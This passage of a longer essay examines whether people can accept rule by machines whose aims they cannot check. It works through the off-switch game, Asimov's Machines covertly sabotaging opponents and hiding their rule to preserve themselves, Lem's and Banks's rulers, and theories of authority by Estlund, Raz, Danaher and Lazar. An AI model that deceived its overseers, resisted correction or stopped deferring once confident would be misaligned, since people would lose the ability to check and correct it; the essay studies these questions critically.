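The second way is to let people revise the score or switch the machine off at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because a sufficiently destructive machine could ruin a missing attribute before the first interval ended. Switching such a machine off immediately gives the best guarantee. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the machine is efficient, meaning it never destroys a resource except to improve its score. People then put into the score the attributes for which a little more would add the most utility *at that moment* for the resources used. At the first split in the table, an extra unit of the first or second good is worth much more than an extra unit of the third, so a score that counts the first two will raise utility. It stops raising utility at the even split, when a little more of any of the three goods would be worth the same.

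Using both methods together can lead to the best outcome. In each round, people choose a new pair, the most and least urgent attributes, and the score covers only those two while the machine leaves the rest untouched. From the split 1, 1, 10, the machine first evens out the first and third goods, which gives 5.5, 1, 5.5 and a total of 5.69. It then evens out the first two, which gives 3.25, 3.25, 5.5 and a total of 5.95. With further rounds, the total approaches 6.

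These guarantees depend on three conditions. The machine must change the world slowly enough for people to react, much as Wiener wanted human understanding to keep pace with the machine's performance. It must not obstruct changes to its goal. The model also assumes that the person sees every attribute at every interval, including those missing from the score, whereas nobody was watching the genes in Lem's medicine case. People no longer need to write a complete goal in advance, but they must notice in time what the current goal omits. That is often easier, since the father in Jacobs's story would certainly have recognised what was wrong with the bargain if someone had described it to him first.

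### A machine that is unsure what people want

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes giving up the fixed goal. His machines would aim only to satisfy people's preferences, but would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before acting and to let people stop it.

The reason is easiest to see in numbers, in a case modelled on *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper that Russell wrote with Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues. Suppose the machine is considering a housing reform. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the reform is worth 10 to people and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. The machine has three options:

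- If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it drops the reform, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the reform and lets people block it, they will do so only when the reform is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Nobody has to force this machine to leave people in control of the switch, because by its own estimate, disabling the switch would lead to a worse result.

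Uncertainty about what people want improves the result even when the machine cannot check with them. In the example with 12 units and square roots, suppose the machine assigns a 50 per cent chance to the third good mattering as much as the others. It maximises its expected total by giving the third good 1⅓ units and each of the others 5⅓. If the third good does matter, the true total is 5.77, compared with 4.90 for a machine that is certain it doesn't. Even a 10 per cent chance raises the total to 5.13. Because a small amount of a neglected good adds a lot to the total, a machine will provide some even if it assigns only a small chance to people wanting it.

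The housing reform calculation assumed that people never make mistakes. Let *q* be the machine's confidence that the reform is good, and *p* the chance that people judge it correctly, whether it is good or bad. Going ahead is then worth 10(2*q* − 1), and asking is worth 10(*p* + *q* − 1). If the machine already leans towards the reform, asking is better only when *p* is greater than *q*. The machine therefore defers to people only as long as it thinks they are more likely to be right than it is. After decades in office, it might be 95 per cent sure of most of its policies, and few voters or ministers could judge them correctly that often. Wiener had made a similar point about slavery. Owners want a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but a slave cannot be completely both, and he thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters.

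*q* measures the machine's confidence, which may differ from its accuracy. This matters if a defender of Russell's proposal answers that a machine which has really learned what people want no longer needs to defer. Suppose its designers gave it a list of things people might value and left one out. The machine would assign zero probability to people valuing that thing, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. However long it studied people, it could become very sure of the best explanation on its list and still neglect the missing value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention a 2018 argument by Eckersley that a machine should always keep some uncertainty about its objective. This would keep it asking for longer, but somebody would still have to decide how much uncertainty it should keep, and about what.

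Even with complete information about everyone's preferences, a machine would still need a rule for choosing between them when they conflict. Suppose it has 12 units to divide between two goods. One citizen cares only about the first good and two care only about the second, and each citizen's satisfaction is the square root of the amount of the good they care about. Maximising their total satisfaction gives 2.4 units to the first good and 9.6 to the second. Making them equally satisfied gives 6 units to each, and following the majority gives all 12 to the second.

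A ruling machine would also influence the behaviour it learned from. People adapt to what they can get and may stop asking for things a government never provides. If the machine took their silence as evidence that they didn't want those things, it would become more confident in a mistake it had helped to cause. The Phools cooperated with their machine, so a machine that inferred their preferences from their conduct would have had little reason to stop.

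## Benevolent rule that cannot be checked, in fiction

People in a real state can rarely be certain that their ruler means well. An author can make a fictional ruler benevolent and then ask whether its subjects still have reason to complain. Isaac Asimov, Stanisław Lem and Iain M. Banks wrote stories that raise this question, although some of these stories leave the reader unsure whether the ruler means well.

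Stories need some care as evidence because their outcomes depend on assumptions the author chose. Kobiela's *Betryzacja i etykosfera* (2022) treats two of Lem's novels as thought experiments, each with starting assumptions and a result that should follow from them. In one, *Return from the Stars* (1961), an astronaut returns to an Earth 127 years older, where people now undergo "betrization", a compulsory treatment in early life that blocks aggression. The treatment also cuts their willingness to take personal risks by an average of 87 per cent. The astronaut thinks people have lost their curiosity and depth of feeling. Readers may blame the loss of aggression, but the faults Lem describes seem to come mostly from the loss of risk-taking. Kobiela doubts that the two losses have to go together, and another author could have imagined a treatment that blocked only aggression.

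The stories differ in whether the ruled know that something rules them, and in whether they can check its aim.

| Story | Ruler | Do the ruled know? | Can they check its aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict" | Four computers that direct the economy | Only in part | No |
| Lem, *Eden* | An unknown group | Officially there is no ruler | No |
| Lem, *Observation on the Spot* | An environment that prevents violence | Yes | In part, by trying to break its rules |
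| Banks, the Culture stories | Vastly intelligent machines called Minds | Yes | In part, through votes and the freedom to leave |

Lem's *Golem XIV* provides a contrast, because its machine might be able to rule but doesn't care to.

### The Machines' small mistakes

"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is the last story in Asimov's collection *I, Robot*. In 2052, four computers called the Machines direct the world economy, one for each region of the Earth. They obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. War, famine and unemployment have ended. People follow the Machines' directions voluntarily because the directions work.

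Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed some small failures. World Steel has produced 20,000 long tons too much, enough to meet only a few days of world demand. A canal in Mexico is two months late, the mercury mines at Almadén in Spain are producing less than they should, and a food plant at Tientsin in China has laid people off. Even so, Byerley believes that such errors should be impossible, and that if the Machines fail, the wars will come back. Deseret News (2026) introduced the story by saying that the Machines were starting to glitch, which is how Byerley sees it at first.

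Byerley asks the research director of the company that built the Machines to check them, and learns that no human could. A team of mathematicians had spent years designing one artificial brain. They used it to calculate a more complicated one, and ten such steps produced the Machines. Byerley then gives a Machine the data on the steel and asks it to explain the surplus. It replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

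An official tells Byerley that false data can't explain the errors, because the Machines reject any figure that doesn't fit the rest. If somebody entered an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit for Iowa, the Machine would not give an answer. Byerley discovers that people connected with the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful men who oppose the Machines. He concludes that they are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their instructions. He plans to outlaw the Society and make everyone in a responsible post swear that they don't belong to it, which he admits would mean some loss of civil liberties.

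Susan Calvin, an expert on the psychology of robots, tells him that disobedience can't have caused the surplus, because a Machine treats each act of disobedience as data and allows for it next time. If the world needs 100 tons of steel and a director always makes 10 per cent more than the Machine tells him to, the Machine can tell him to make 91. Since the Machines don't make mistakes either, she infers that they intended the surplus.

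To see why, Calvin looks at who was harmed by the errors. Rama Vrasayana owned a plant that extracted iodine from brine. The Machine let a more efficient plant open in the same city without warning him to modernise or merge. His business failed and he took a lesser job with the competitor. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, resigned after a cave-in that killed nobody. He insisted that he had followed the Machine and that it had given a different answer the first time. The company that controlled the mercury mines is selling them, and Calvin expects the directors of World Steel to lose their hold on the industry.

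In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", Susan Calvin believes the Machines have extended the First Law from individual humans to humanity. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and losing the Machines would cause the worst disruption, so they protect themselves first. They move their opponents out of positions of influence, harming each as little as possible. They don't explain this because learning that the Machines are steering their future would make people unhappy and hurt their pride, which the Machines also count as harm.

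The population knows that the Machines run the economy but not that they decide who holds power in it. This fits what Lem later called cryptocracy, rule by hidden decisions. Konior's *Existential Technologies* explains the term more broadly, as leaving too much responsibility to machines. In that sense the Machines' open management of food and steel would count too.

### How much Calvin knows

Calvin admits that her theory is a guess, though one based on a lifetime's experience with robots. It depends on the research director's assurance that the Machines cannot be wrong, but he cannot check them. There is also some evidence of ordinary decline. In the Eastern Region, waste has risen from about a thousandth of one per cent of output to nearly a tenth of one per cent, while the yeast industry that feeds the region has grown twentyfold. The regional head blames the growing complexity of the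 work, and he may be right even if Calvin's theory is true.

The link between the failures and the Society for Humanity is harder to explain by complexity. But Byerley mentions only the failures that come to mind and says there are more like them. Neither he nor Calvin finds out whether members of the Society were responsible for the others.

Even if Calvin is right that the Machines arranged the errors, it doesn't follow that they care about humanity. A machine that cared only about its own survival would also remove its opponents, refuse to explain and keep the damage small enough not to alarm people. Readers can rule out such a machine because Asimov's robots are built so that they must obey the First Law, but Byerley has only the builders' word for that.

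Even a Machine with the right aim would lack some relevant information. A textile firm still employs buyers who judge cotton by feeling a tuft of it, because they cannot put what they feel into figures. A Mexican project once ran short of workers because the neighbourhood had too few women, and nobody had thought to give the Machine data about sex. In both cases people had relevant knowledge that the Machine lacked, whereas Calvin supposes that the Machines can work out the ultimate good of humanity from "infinite factors" that people don't have.

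### A government that denies it exists

In *Eden* (1959), Lem describes a ruler that is much better hidden and does far more harm. Six people crash on an unknown planet. They find a factory that makes objects, melts them down and makes them again, and ditches full of dead natives, whom they call doublers. Rottensteiner (2019) recounts in *Eden by Stanisław Lem* that a doubler scientist eventually gives them a partial explanation. Somebody tried to remake the population genetically, the attempt went wrong, and many of the deformed doublers it produced were killed as unfit to live. The planet's unidentified rulers maintain that there was no experiment, that the deformed doublers have a disease, and that there is no government.

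Whoever started the experiment presumably meant to improve the population, and that is the closest thing to benevolent rule on the planet. The rulers keep control by managing what each group of doublers can learn. One settlement works like a prison camp without guards, where the inmates apparently stay by choice. Kirkus Reviews describes the government as so secretive "that it denies its own existence". This protects it better than ordinary secrecy would, because the doublers have nobody to petition or overthrow. People on Asimov's Earth who suffer from a shortage at least know which Machine to complain about.

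The crew considers intervening but decides not to, because they don't understand what they have seen. SF in Translation's *Eden by Stanislaw Lem* points out that the crew describes the planet with words from Earth, such as oppression and internment, which may not apply there. Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon* says readers in the 1950s must have been reminded of Orwell, but it treats doubt about mutual understanding as the novel's most important issue. For instance, the crew takes a crowd of doublers to be frightened, although doublers have no faces. Ditches full of bodies are less ambiguous, but even there the crew cannot tell at first whether the dead were executed or hunted.

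### Harm made impossible

In *Observation on the Spot* (1982), Lem imagines a society inside an "ethicosphere", an artificial environment that makes it physically impossible for people to harm one another. Kobiela calls it a "nanotechnology of ethics". People in the ethicosphere can still want to hit a neighbour, whereas betrization, a biotechnology, changes people so that attacking somebody never comes to mind.

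The novel also gives a reason to build an ethicosphere. The philosopher Xirax observes that in our world it is easier to destroy than to create, and easier to kill than to bring to life. In an impartial world each pair would be equally easy, and in a kind one it would be easier to save people than to kill them. By making killing harder, an ethicosphere brings one small part of our world closer to the kind one. Because of his Jewish origins, Lem had to hide to survive the German occupation of Lwów. The critic Jerzy Jarzębski, whom Kobiela quotes, believes that the horror of the war drove Lem to keep trying to design a happy and safe society. Even so, Lem tended to think that the defects of such designs outweighed their benefits.

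The residents of an ethicosphere can check part of its aim by trying to hit someone. But an environment that prevents harm needs some way of deciding what harm is. It has to let a surgeon cut someone but stop a robber from doing so. It also has to decide whether to stop boxers, who agree to be hit, climbers, who endanger only themselves, and a speech that may hurt nobody until the crowd starts to riot. A court that ruled on such cases could publish its reasons, and people could argue with them, but an environment that works only by preventing things gives no reasons, so the residents would have to infer its definition of harm from the actions it blocks.

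They would also lose a source of information. When thousands of people break a law, the government learns that something is wrong with the law or with the way people live. If nobody can break the rules, people obey bad rules as consistently as good ones, so their obedience doesn't show which rules are bad.

### Curious machines

Lem's *Golem XIV* (1973) is about a supercomputer that the American military builds to serve its strategy. Brown describes how its builders try to instil fixed values in it, including the national interest and obedience to the President. Golem tells a meeting of experts that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or America's position in the world, and it doesn't change its mind when they threaten to dismantle it. It has no interest in power either, and the only trait it shares with people is curiosity.

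Conversation with Golem gives people little evidence about its aims, because it can take on any personality it likes. Its refusal is better evidence, because a machine that secretly wanted power would have done well to feign loyalty and stay in charge of military strategy. But having no interest in power doesn't make a machine safe. Asimov's Machines don't want power for its own sake either, but they take it because they need it to protect humanity. A machine that cared only about finding things out might take control of power stations to run more computers. Golem's builders had also failed to give it the values they wanted, so they were lucky that it was indifferent to power.

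Banks put machines with a similar trait in charge of a civilisation. His Culture novels describe some thirty trillion people who live mostly in artificial habitats and ships, free from want and disease. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* calls the Minds artificial intelligences "of almost infinite scope and power" and says they govern the worlds people live in. Banks explained how the society works in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994).

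Anyone can call a vote on any issue at any time, and everyone the result would affect, human or machine, can take part. Machines usually carry out the decision and monitor it. Humans take turns as liaison officers and have little executive power. People matter less on a starship, because the Mind doesn't need them to run it. Banks places their status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests ask for a detour to watch a supernova.

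The Culture has no laws. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he doesn't kill again. The ethicosphere does roughly the same to everyone, before anyone has committed a crime. People may leave the Culture for another civilisation, but they lose access to its technology, and its agents watch how they enter their new home.

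Banks argues that the real world's planned economies always lacked the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of citizens in setting goals and in designing and carrying out the plans. The Culture's people can vote on goals whenever they like, but machines now do most of the designing and carrying out. This looks like a fault by his own standard for a planned economy, though he may not regard it as one because he presents the Culture as having gone beyond planning.

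He argues that the Minds don't turn on people or convert the galaxy into copies of themselves because they would find a uniform universe boring. Understanding something is only interesting while part of it is still unknown. This argument applies only to a machine that cares about being interested. The Culture's machines do, because other machines design them to want to live, to experience things and to understand. But Golem is at least as curious and wants nothing to do with human affairs. Curiosity alone evidently doesn't determine how a machine will treat people, so the Culture's humans have to rely on whatever else the Minds' designers put in.

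### The argument from good results

Calvin believes that Byerley is himself a robot who passes for human. Nobody can prove it, because he arranged for the destruction of his body when he died. When this shocks the narrator of *I, Robot*, she asks what difference it would make, since he was a very good mayor. Many readers feel the same way about the Minds. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People can judge the results of the rule they live under.
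2. Good results in the past are a reliable sign of good results in the future.
3. Self-government has no worth beyond its results.
4. People whose ruler has governed well therefore have no need to inspect it.

**Judging the results.** The Culture offers the best support for the premise that people can judge the Minds' rule by its results. Its people can change sex over about a year, so if life became worse for women than for men, the number of women would fall and everyone would notice. They can also drug themselves at will through glands in their bodies. If most chose to spend their lives in a stupor, Banks suggests, they would know that something was badly wrong with reality. These signals come from what people do, so they don't depend on figures that the Minds publish. But people can choose only among the options they have, so their choices wouldn't reveal something that every available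 way of life lacked.

The doublers in *Eden* can see the dead, but they cannot judge their ruler by the deaths if they believe a disease caused them. People can judge a ruler by its results only if they know which results it caused, and that takes some knowledge of what the ruler did. Asimov's officials make a milder version of the same mistake. They see every error, but attribute the errors to complexity, labour troubles and bad management.

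The standard people judge by can also change. In *Return from the Stars*, people have given up exploring space and don't miss it. They would probably say, sincerely, that betrization had been a success. The astronaut disagrees, but he is biased too, because he grew up in a violent society and made a career of taking risks. Neither is clearly the right judge. A ruler that can alter what people want can therefore raise its approval without governing any better.

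**Predicting the future.** Calvin herself undermines this premise. She suggests that the best thing for humanity might be a farming society with fewer people, or one in which everybody belongs to a caste, and that if so, the Machines will move society in that direction. People can't tell from years of full employment which of these to expect. They would have to know what the Machines count as good, and they can't determine that from a record of the Machines' behaviour.

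A ruler's good treatment of its people is nevertheless much better evidence of its aims if it could long have discarded them without harming itself than if it still needed their consent. In the Eastern Region, the Machine has been working in earnest for about ten years, and all that time it has had enemies who might persuade people to abandon it, so it has had a reason to behave well whatever its aim. The Culture is about nine thousand years old. At first, its humans and machines struggled together to survive in space, so good treatment in that period proves little. For most of the time since then, the Minds have been able to do without humans and have gone on looking after them.

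This evidence also has limits, because the Culture keeps building new Minds, and the record of old Minds is evidence about a new one only if the design methods stay reliable. Banks mentions that a small number of the Culture's machines turn out with personality problems, and that the others offer them a redesign, a smaller role or exile. Having many Minds provides some protection. When ships and habitats voted on whether to fight the Idirans, those that opposed the war broke away and declared themselves neutral, and some never came back. If one Mind went wrong, others could presumably oppose it. Asimov's four Machines provide no such protection, because each treats the correctness of the other three as part of its data.

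**The worth of self-government.** Banks writes that people hate feeling useless as well as exploited. The Culture's humans have solved their obvious problems and would find enjoyment alone slightly empty, so they take comfort in the good works of Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations. Few of them can join it, so most feel useful only second-hand. In Asimov's story, members of the Society for Humanity complain of being the Machine's "office-boy", and the head of the European Region compares her people's peaceful life to that of the Greeks under Rome, calling it "a sort of death" but a restful one.

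Someone who thinks only results matter can accept all of this, because feeling useless is a bad result that a good ruler will prevent. But a ruler could prevent it by deception. On two imaginary ships, the passengers vote on the route every month. One ship follows the vote. The other has already chosen the route, and arranges what it tells the passengers so that they always vote for it. Both groups see the same stars and feel equally in charge. If only results matter, and results means how people's lives go for them, neither ship is better, yet most people would probably rather be on the first.

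A defender could say that this preference is a habit. People who manipulate votes usually want something at the voters' expense, so we distrust manipulation even when a thought experiment has removed the harm. That may explain part of the preference. But Asimov's Machines conceal what they do because people would be hurt to learn that they no longer govern themselves, which makes sense only if people care about governing themselves. If they care about actually doing so, and not just about believing that they do, the Machines have taken something they value and only kept them from noticing. Theories of legitimacy address whether an absence of self-government can also make a ruler's commands less binding.

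### Accepting such a ruler, or refusing it

Calvin makes her best point when Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future. She answers that it never really had one, because it was always at the mercy of the weather, the fortunes of war and economic forces it did not understand. Byerley has just described five centuries of European wars over dynasties, religion, empires and ideologies, questions that force never settled. Someone who would have died in the next of these wars has a strong claim against anyone who would rather risk that war than give up the ability to inspect the government.

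The story also compares how the human ruler and the Machines treat the same small group of opponents, the Society for Humanity. The ruler is ready to ban the organisation and suspend civil liberties because of a theory that Calvin considers false. The Machines remove members from their positions but leave them able to earn a living, so a member would be safer under the Machines.

A rough calculation shows what this case depends on. Suppose that human rule carries a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that kills a tenth of the 3.3 billion people on Asimov's Earth. Ignoring changes in population, the expected number of deaths over fifty years is

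50 × 0.01 × 330 million = 165 million

or 5 per cent of the population. Suppose that the Machines would prevent every such war, but that there is some chance that they have an aim that will lead them to kill everybody within those fifty years. Counting only these deaths, people should accept the Machines if that chance is below 5 per cent and refuse them if it is above. Over two hundred years the threshold would be 20 per cent, though somebody who also counted the generations that would never be born would set it much lower.

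The figures are invented, but anyone defending the Machines needs to estimate that chance, and a record of good results is little help. The estimate has to come from knowing how the machine was built or from looking inside it, but Asimov's characters have only the company's assurance.

Another reason to refuse is that if people accept any unexplained ruler that governs well, a ruler with bad aims only has to govern well until nobody can remove it. Calvin says that the Machines can already no longer be removed, because they control the economy and will deal with any opponent as they dealt with the Society. A population that wanted to reconsider would depend on the Machines for food, steel and power.

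The Culture's people are better placed because they can leave. Banks thinks life in space favours this, since a self-sufficient ship is hard to hold by force. Being able to leave limits how much they lose if their trust turns out to be mistaken, provided they find out in time and the Minds still let them go. But it doesn't let them inspect a Mind, and leaving is hard for people who have never lived without the Culture's medicine.

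## Whether an unexplained ruler can have authority

Suppose a machine that rations fuel orders a household to keep its rooms at 17 degrees all winter. The household can ask whether the order is wise, and also whether it has any duty to obey. David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) separates these questions. It defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. If the machine has that power, the household does wrong by turning up the heating, even if nobody finds out. Legitimacy, in his sense, means that a state is morally permitted to issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them, so officials may fine the household if the machine has legitimacy. A machine with neither could still cut off the gas, and its orders could still be good advice.

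### Being right and being the boss

An old argument for rule by experts compares politics with medicine. Nobody would hold a vote on how to perform an operation, so it seems odd to hold one on a difficult law. Estlund answers that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so a government of experts needs some other basis for its authority. Its supporters usually offer the experts' knowledge:

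1. Some political decisions are better than others, whoever makes them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions these are.
3. If some people know better, they should rule.
4. Those people should therefore rule.

Estlund accepts that there are better decisions (1) and that some people know more about them (2). He calls the step from knowledge to rule (3) the "expert/boss fallacy", and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he tests the step with Catholics in place of experts. If whoever is right may rule, then the truth of Catholicism would be enough to let Catholics rule everyone else. Few people would accept that, and Estlund thinks the argument is no better for economists.

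His own argument goes like this:

1. Nobody has authority over others without a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept.
2. Whichever group claims to know best, some qualified points of view can doubt its claim.
3. A group's superior knowledge therefore does not give it authority.

The acceptability requirement (1) does not give everyone a veto. Someone who thinks his race should rule the others will reject any principle of equality, and his objection carries no weight. But a qualified view can still be false. An atheist may doubt that the pope knows God's will, and Estlund thinks her doubt blocks the pope's authority over her even if the pope does know it. The claim about doubt (2) depends partly on history. Caplan's research on educated voters had allowed for the effects of race, class, gender and religion. Estlund replied that people now know to check for those factors,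 but can reasonably worry that education brings other biases nobody has thought of yet.

In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan answers that "because I know best", if true, is a more satisfactory reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". He adds that general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. He would be right if "qualified" just meant "willing to accept democracy". Estlund admits that the boundaries of "qualified" need more work, which makes the charge hard to settle.

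Estlund argues that democracy's authority depends partly on how well it tends to decide, not on numbers alone. Tossing a coin between two policies would be fair, since citizens would be equal in having no influence on the result, but hardly anyone would feel bound by it. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a convict he privately believes is innocent, and within limits the verdict binds him even if it is wrong. It binds him partly because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, tend to convict only the guilty. Democratic laws bind people for similar reasons. Democracy does better than chance, and no other procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view does as well.

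Estlund allows that a procedure more accurate than democracy might exist. Suppose a parliament picks the better of two policies 60 times in 100, and a machine would do so 90 times. If qualified people can doubt the machine, the parliament has authority and the machine doesn't, and the country makes 30 more bad decisions in every hundred than it would under the machine. Anyone who thinks that is too many has a reason to reject the acceptability requirement.

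A machine is easier to accept than a class of experts in one respect, because it need not rank any citizen above another. A voter who would resent losing influence to graduates might not mind if everybody lost it equally. A record of accurate published forecasts could also remove reasonable doubt about the machine's ability to predict. But a ruler must also rank outcomes, and accurate forecasts don't show how the machine ranks them. Auditors often fail to find aims planted in a language model, so a citizen can doubt a ruling machine's aim without being crazy or vicious. Even if inspectors established the aim beyond doubt, qualified people could still reject it.

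Lippert-Rasmussen's critique, *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that Estlund has not blocked every kind of rule by experts. The people who know best may be better placed to make only a few decisions for a short time, so they need not be a permanent elite. During a gas leak, qualified people could hardly dispute that the gas engineers know which valve to close. Cases like this weaken the claim about doubt (2) for narrow matters, but they give little support to a machine that governs everything.

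### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks when anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", starts from the reasons people already have. The household in the example has reasons to keep a baby warm, to save money and to leave enough fuel for the hospital, but it doesn't know how much fuel the country has. On Raz's account, the machine has authority over the household if these conditions hold:

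- **Normal justification.** The household will act better on its own reasons by following the orders than by working out for itself what to do.
- **Dependence.** The orders rest on reasons that apply to the household.
- **Independence.** The matter is not one where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

The list does not include consent, voting or explanation, so a machine that nobody understood could in principle meet every condition. But its authority would vary by person and subject, whereas a ruling machine's orders are supposed to bind everyone. The machine might have authority over the household about fuel but not about schools. It might have no authority over a neighbour who runs the fuel depot and knows the stocks better than the machine does.

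Philosophers disagree about whether Raz's account needs a further condition, that people reliably believe its other conditions are met. Without it, a machine could have authority that nobody had grounds to recognise. For example, if a stranger at a crossroads knew the only safe road and ordered travellers to take it, those who ignored him would breach a duty they had no means of discovering. If the condition is added, an opaque machine has authority only to the extent that people can find out how well it serves them.

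When decisions are small and repeated, people can often tell whether obeying an unexplained ruler helps them. A driver might obey a navigation program on odd days and choose her own route on even days. If, over several months, her journeys average 30 minutes when she obeys and 36 when she doesn't, she has good evidence that obeying helps, without having looked inside the program. The test works because she knows what she wants and can compare many results. A country has only one history, so its people can't make the same comparison. They might also do well under a machine only because its objective hasn't yet conflicted with theirs, as when a regulator pursues tax revenue and incomes happen to rise.

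*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* describes two further difficulties that would remain even if the machine were transparent. People may be unable to weigh the value of acting on better reasons against the value of deciding for themselves. Suppose a machine would choose more wisely than the citizens between exploring space and redesigning the human body. It is hard to say how much wiser its choice would have to be before they should let the machine decide, because the two values have no common scale. The reasons may also be too vague for anyone to tell whether obedience has improved matters.

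The dependence condition is the hardest to check from outside. In Lem's medicine case, the medicine protects people's teeth, so anyone who takes it on the machine's orders acts on a good reason. But the machine promotes the medicine because it lowers the birth rate. Its order therefore doesn't rest on the reason people have for obeying it, and nobody could discover this by checking whether the medicine protects their teeth.

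### From experts to algorithms

In 2016 John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, extended Estlund's argument to algorithms. By "algocracy" he means government in which computer algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so shape what people inside and outside the system can do. He isn't describing a seizure of power by computers, and officials may still sign every order. His argument has these steps:

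1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits both.
3. Reliance on algorithms is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the loss of understanding with Amazon's warehouses. People used to stock warehouses by putting similar things together. Amazon's "chaotic storage" program puts each item wherever there is room, and workers need a computed route to find anything. The system wastes less, and everyone knows its purpose, but no human could keep track of it. Danaher fears that the same will happen to public decisions as governments add one convenient system after another, until nobody can understand the whole.

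The warehouse is a mild case, because a worker who reaches the shelf can see whether the item is there. A citizen picked by a program for a tax audit has no such check. Danaher thinks it would not be enough for her to know that the program picks likely tax evaders, because a government that respects her as a moral equal must let her scrutinise the factors the program relies on, though not every detail of how it combines them.

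The first premise combines participation and understanding, but citizens can have one without the other. They might vote every year on the targets of a machine they could not understand, or they might be able to follow every step it took but have no vote. Someone who cares mostly about participation would prefer the first arrangement and would find opacity less threatening than Danaher does.

Danaher's conclusion is also modest, because he thinks legitimacy depends on both procedures and results. An algorithm may catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss. He cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that some members of the majority may dislike it for that reason. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, because programmers can build their own biases into a system. But the benefits make him doubt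 that people should resist such systems outright.

He also doubts that people can easily keep the benefits while recovering the understanding. One proposal is to give each citizen a personal AI that explains the government's algorithms. Most citizens could not build one and would have to trust whoever did, so they would depend on experts again. *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, a later chapter, takes the more balanced view that government by algorithm can both free and enslave people.

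### Disagreement as a fault to repair

Danaher first worked out his argument from a 2013 essay by Morozov, in a post published by IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies. Morozov's best-known complaint, however, is against "algorithmic regulation" and does not depend on opacity. He makes it in *The rise of data and the death of politics* (Morozov, 2014). The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly has promoted algorithmic regulation, using the spam filter as his model. Nobody can list every trick spammers will invent, so users mark unwanted messages and the filter keeps adjusting its rules. O'Reilly says such systems work because they rely on "a deep understanding of the desired outcome" and regular checks that they are achieving it.

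People who use email mostly agree about what counts as spam, but Morozov objects that politics lacks this kind of agreement. Everyone may want health, education and security, but people disagree about whether markets or the state should provide them, and that choice shapes what they get. He gives the example of Italy's "income meter", which compares what people spend with the income they declare. It could catch small tax evaders very efficiently and still miss rich families who keep their money offshore or have exemptions written into the law. A government that judged the meter only by whether it worked would overlook who benefited from it.

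O'Reilly could answer that citizens should vote on the outcomes and leave the machine to pursue them. Morozov would probably start his reply with O'Reilly's advice that governments adopt such methods where the methods have no demonstrable ill effects. Deciding what counts as an ill effect is itself a political choice. Efficiency is also easier to measure than the other things people value in a democracy, so arguments for efficiency tend to prevail when somebody demands evidence.

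Morozov traces the idea back to Ashby's "homeostat", a device of four connected units that rearranged themselves after a disturbance until they were stable again. It needed no list of possible disturbances. Applied to a society, the same design would treat a protest as a disturbance. If the number of marches exceeded a set limit, the regulator could change the policy people were marching against, pay the marchers to stay at home, or make marching harder. Each would restore stability, and nothing in the design favours the first. Members of a parliament can at least consider whether the marchers are right, though they may cynically aim only to restore stability.

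Morozov ends his essay with the one sentence he takes from Lem, which is that society cannot give up "the burden of having to decide about its own fate" for the sake of the cybernetic regulator. He introduces it as part of a pointed critique of cybernetics. This makes Lem sound more hostile than he was, since in the same chapter of *Summa Technologiae* he recommends using cybernetic models to study society. Morozov uses neither the drinking-water case nor the medicine case. But the sentence suits his purpose, because Lem's point about self-government also applies to a machine that everybody understands.

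### Who can demand an explanation

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, separates what people use power for, how they use it and who they are. For him, legitimacy concerns only *how*, and means keeping to proper limits and procedures. Authority concerns *who*, and comes from democratic authorisation. Both terms are narrower than Estlund's. His argument runs roughly as follows:

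1. Power over other people needs justification, because it threatens their liberty, their equality and their control over their shared life.
2. Those who govern can fully justify their power only if they use it in the right way and the governed have authorised them.
3. They cannot meet these standards unless the governed can tell whether they are meeting them.
4. The governed can tell only if those who govern can explain their decisions.
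5. Those who govern, with computers or without, therefore owe explanations to the community.

Lazar calls the third step the publicity requirement. He supports it by imagining a state that acts only in justifiable ways, but whose citizens can never find out whether it stays within its limits. The citizens could not hold this state to account, and he thinks it could hardly count as legitimate.

In another example, a town uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random. It tells each of them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter that she didn't drop. A constable's order would give her a reason to do it, but she can't tell whether he is a constable or a busybody. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority.

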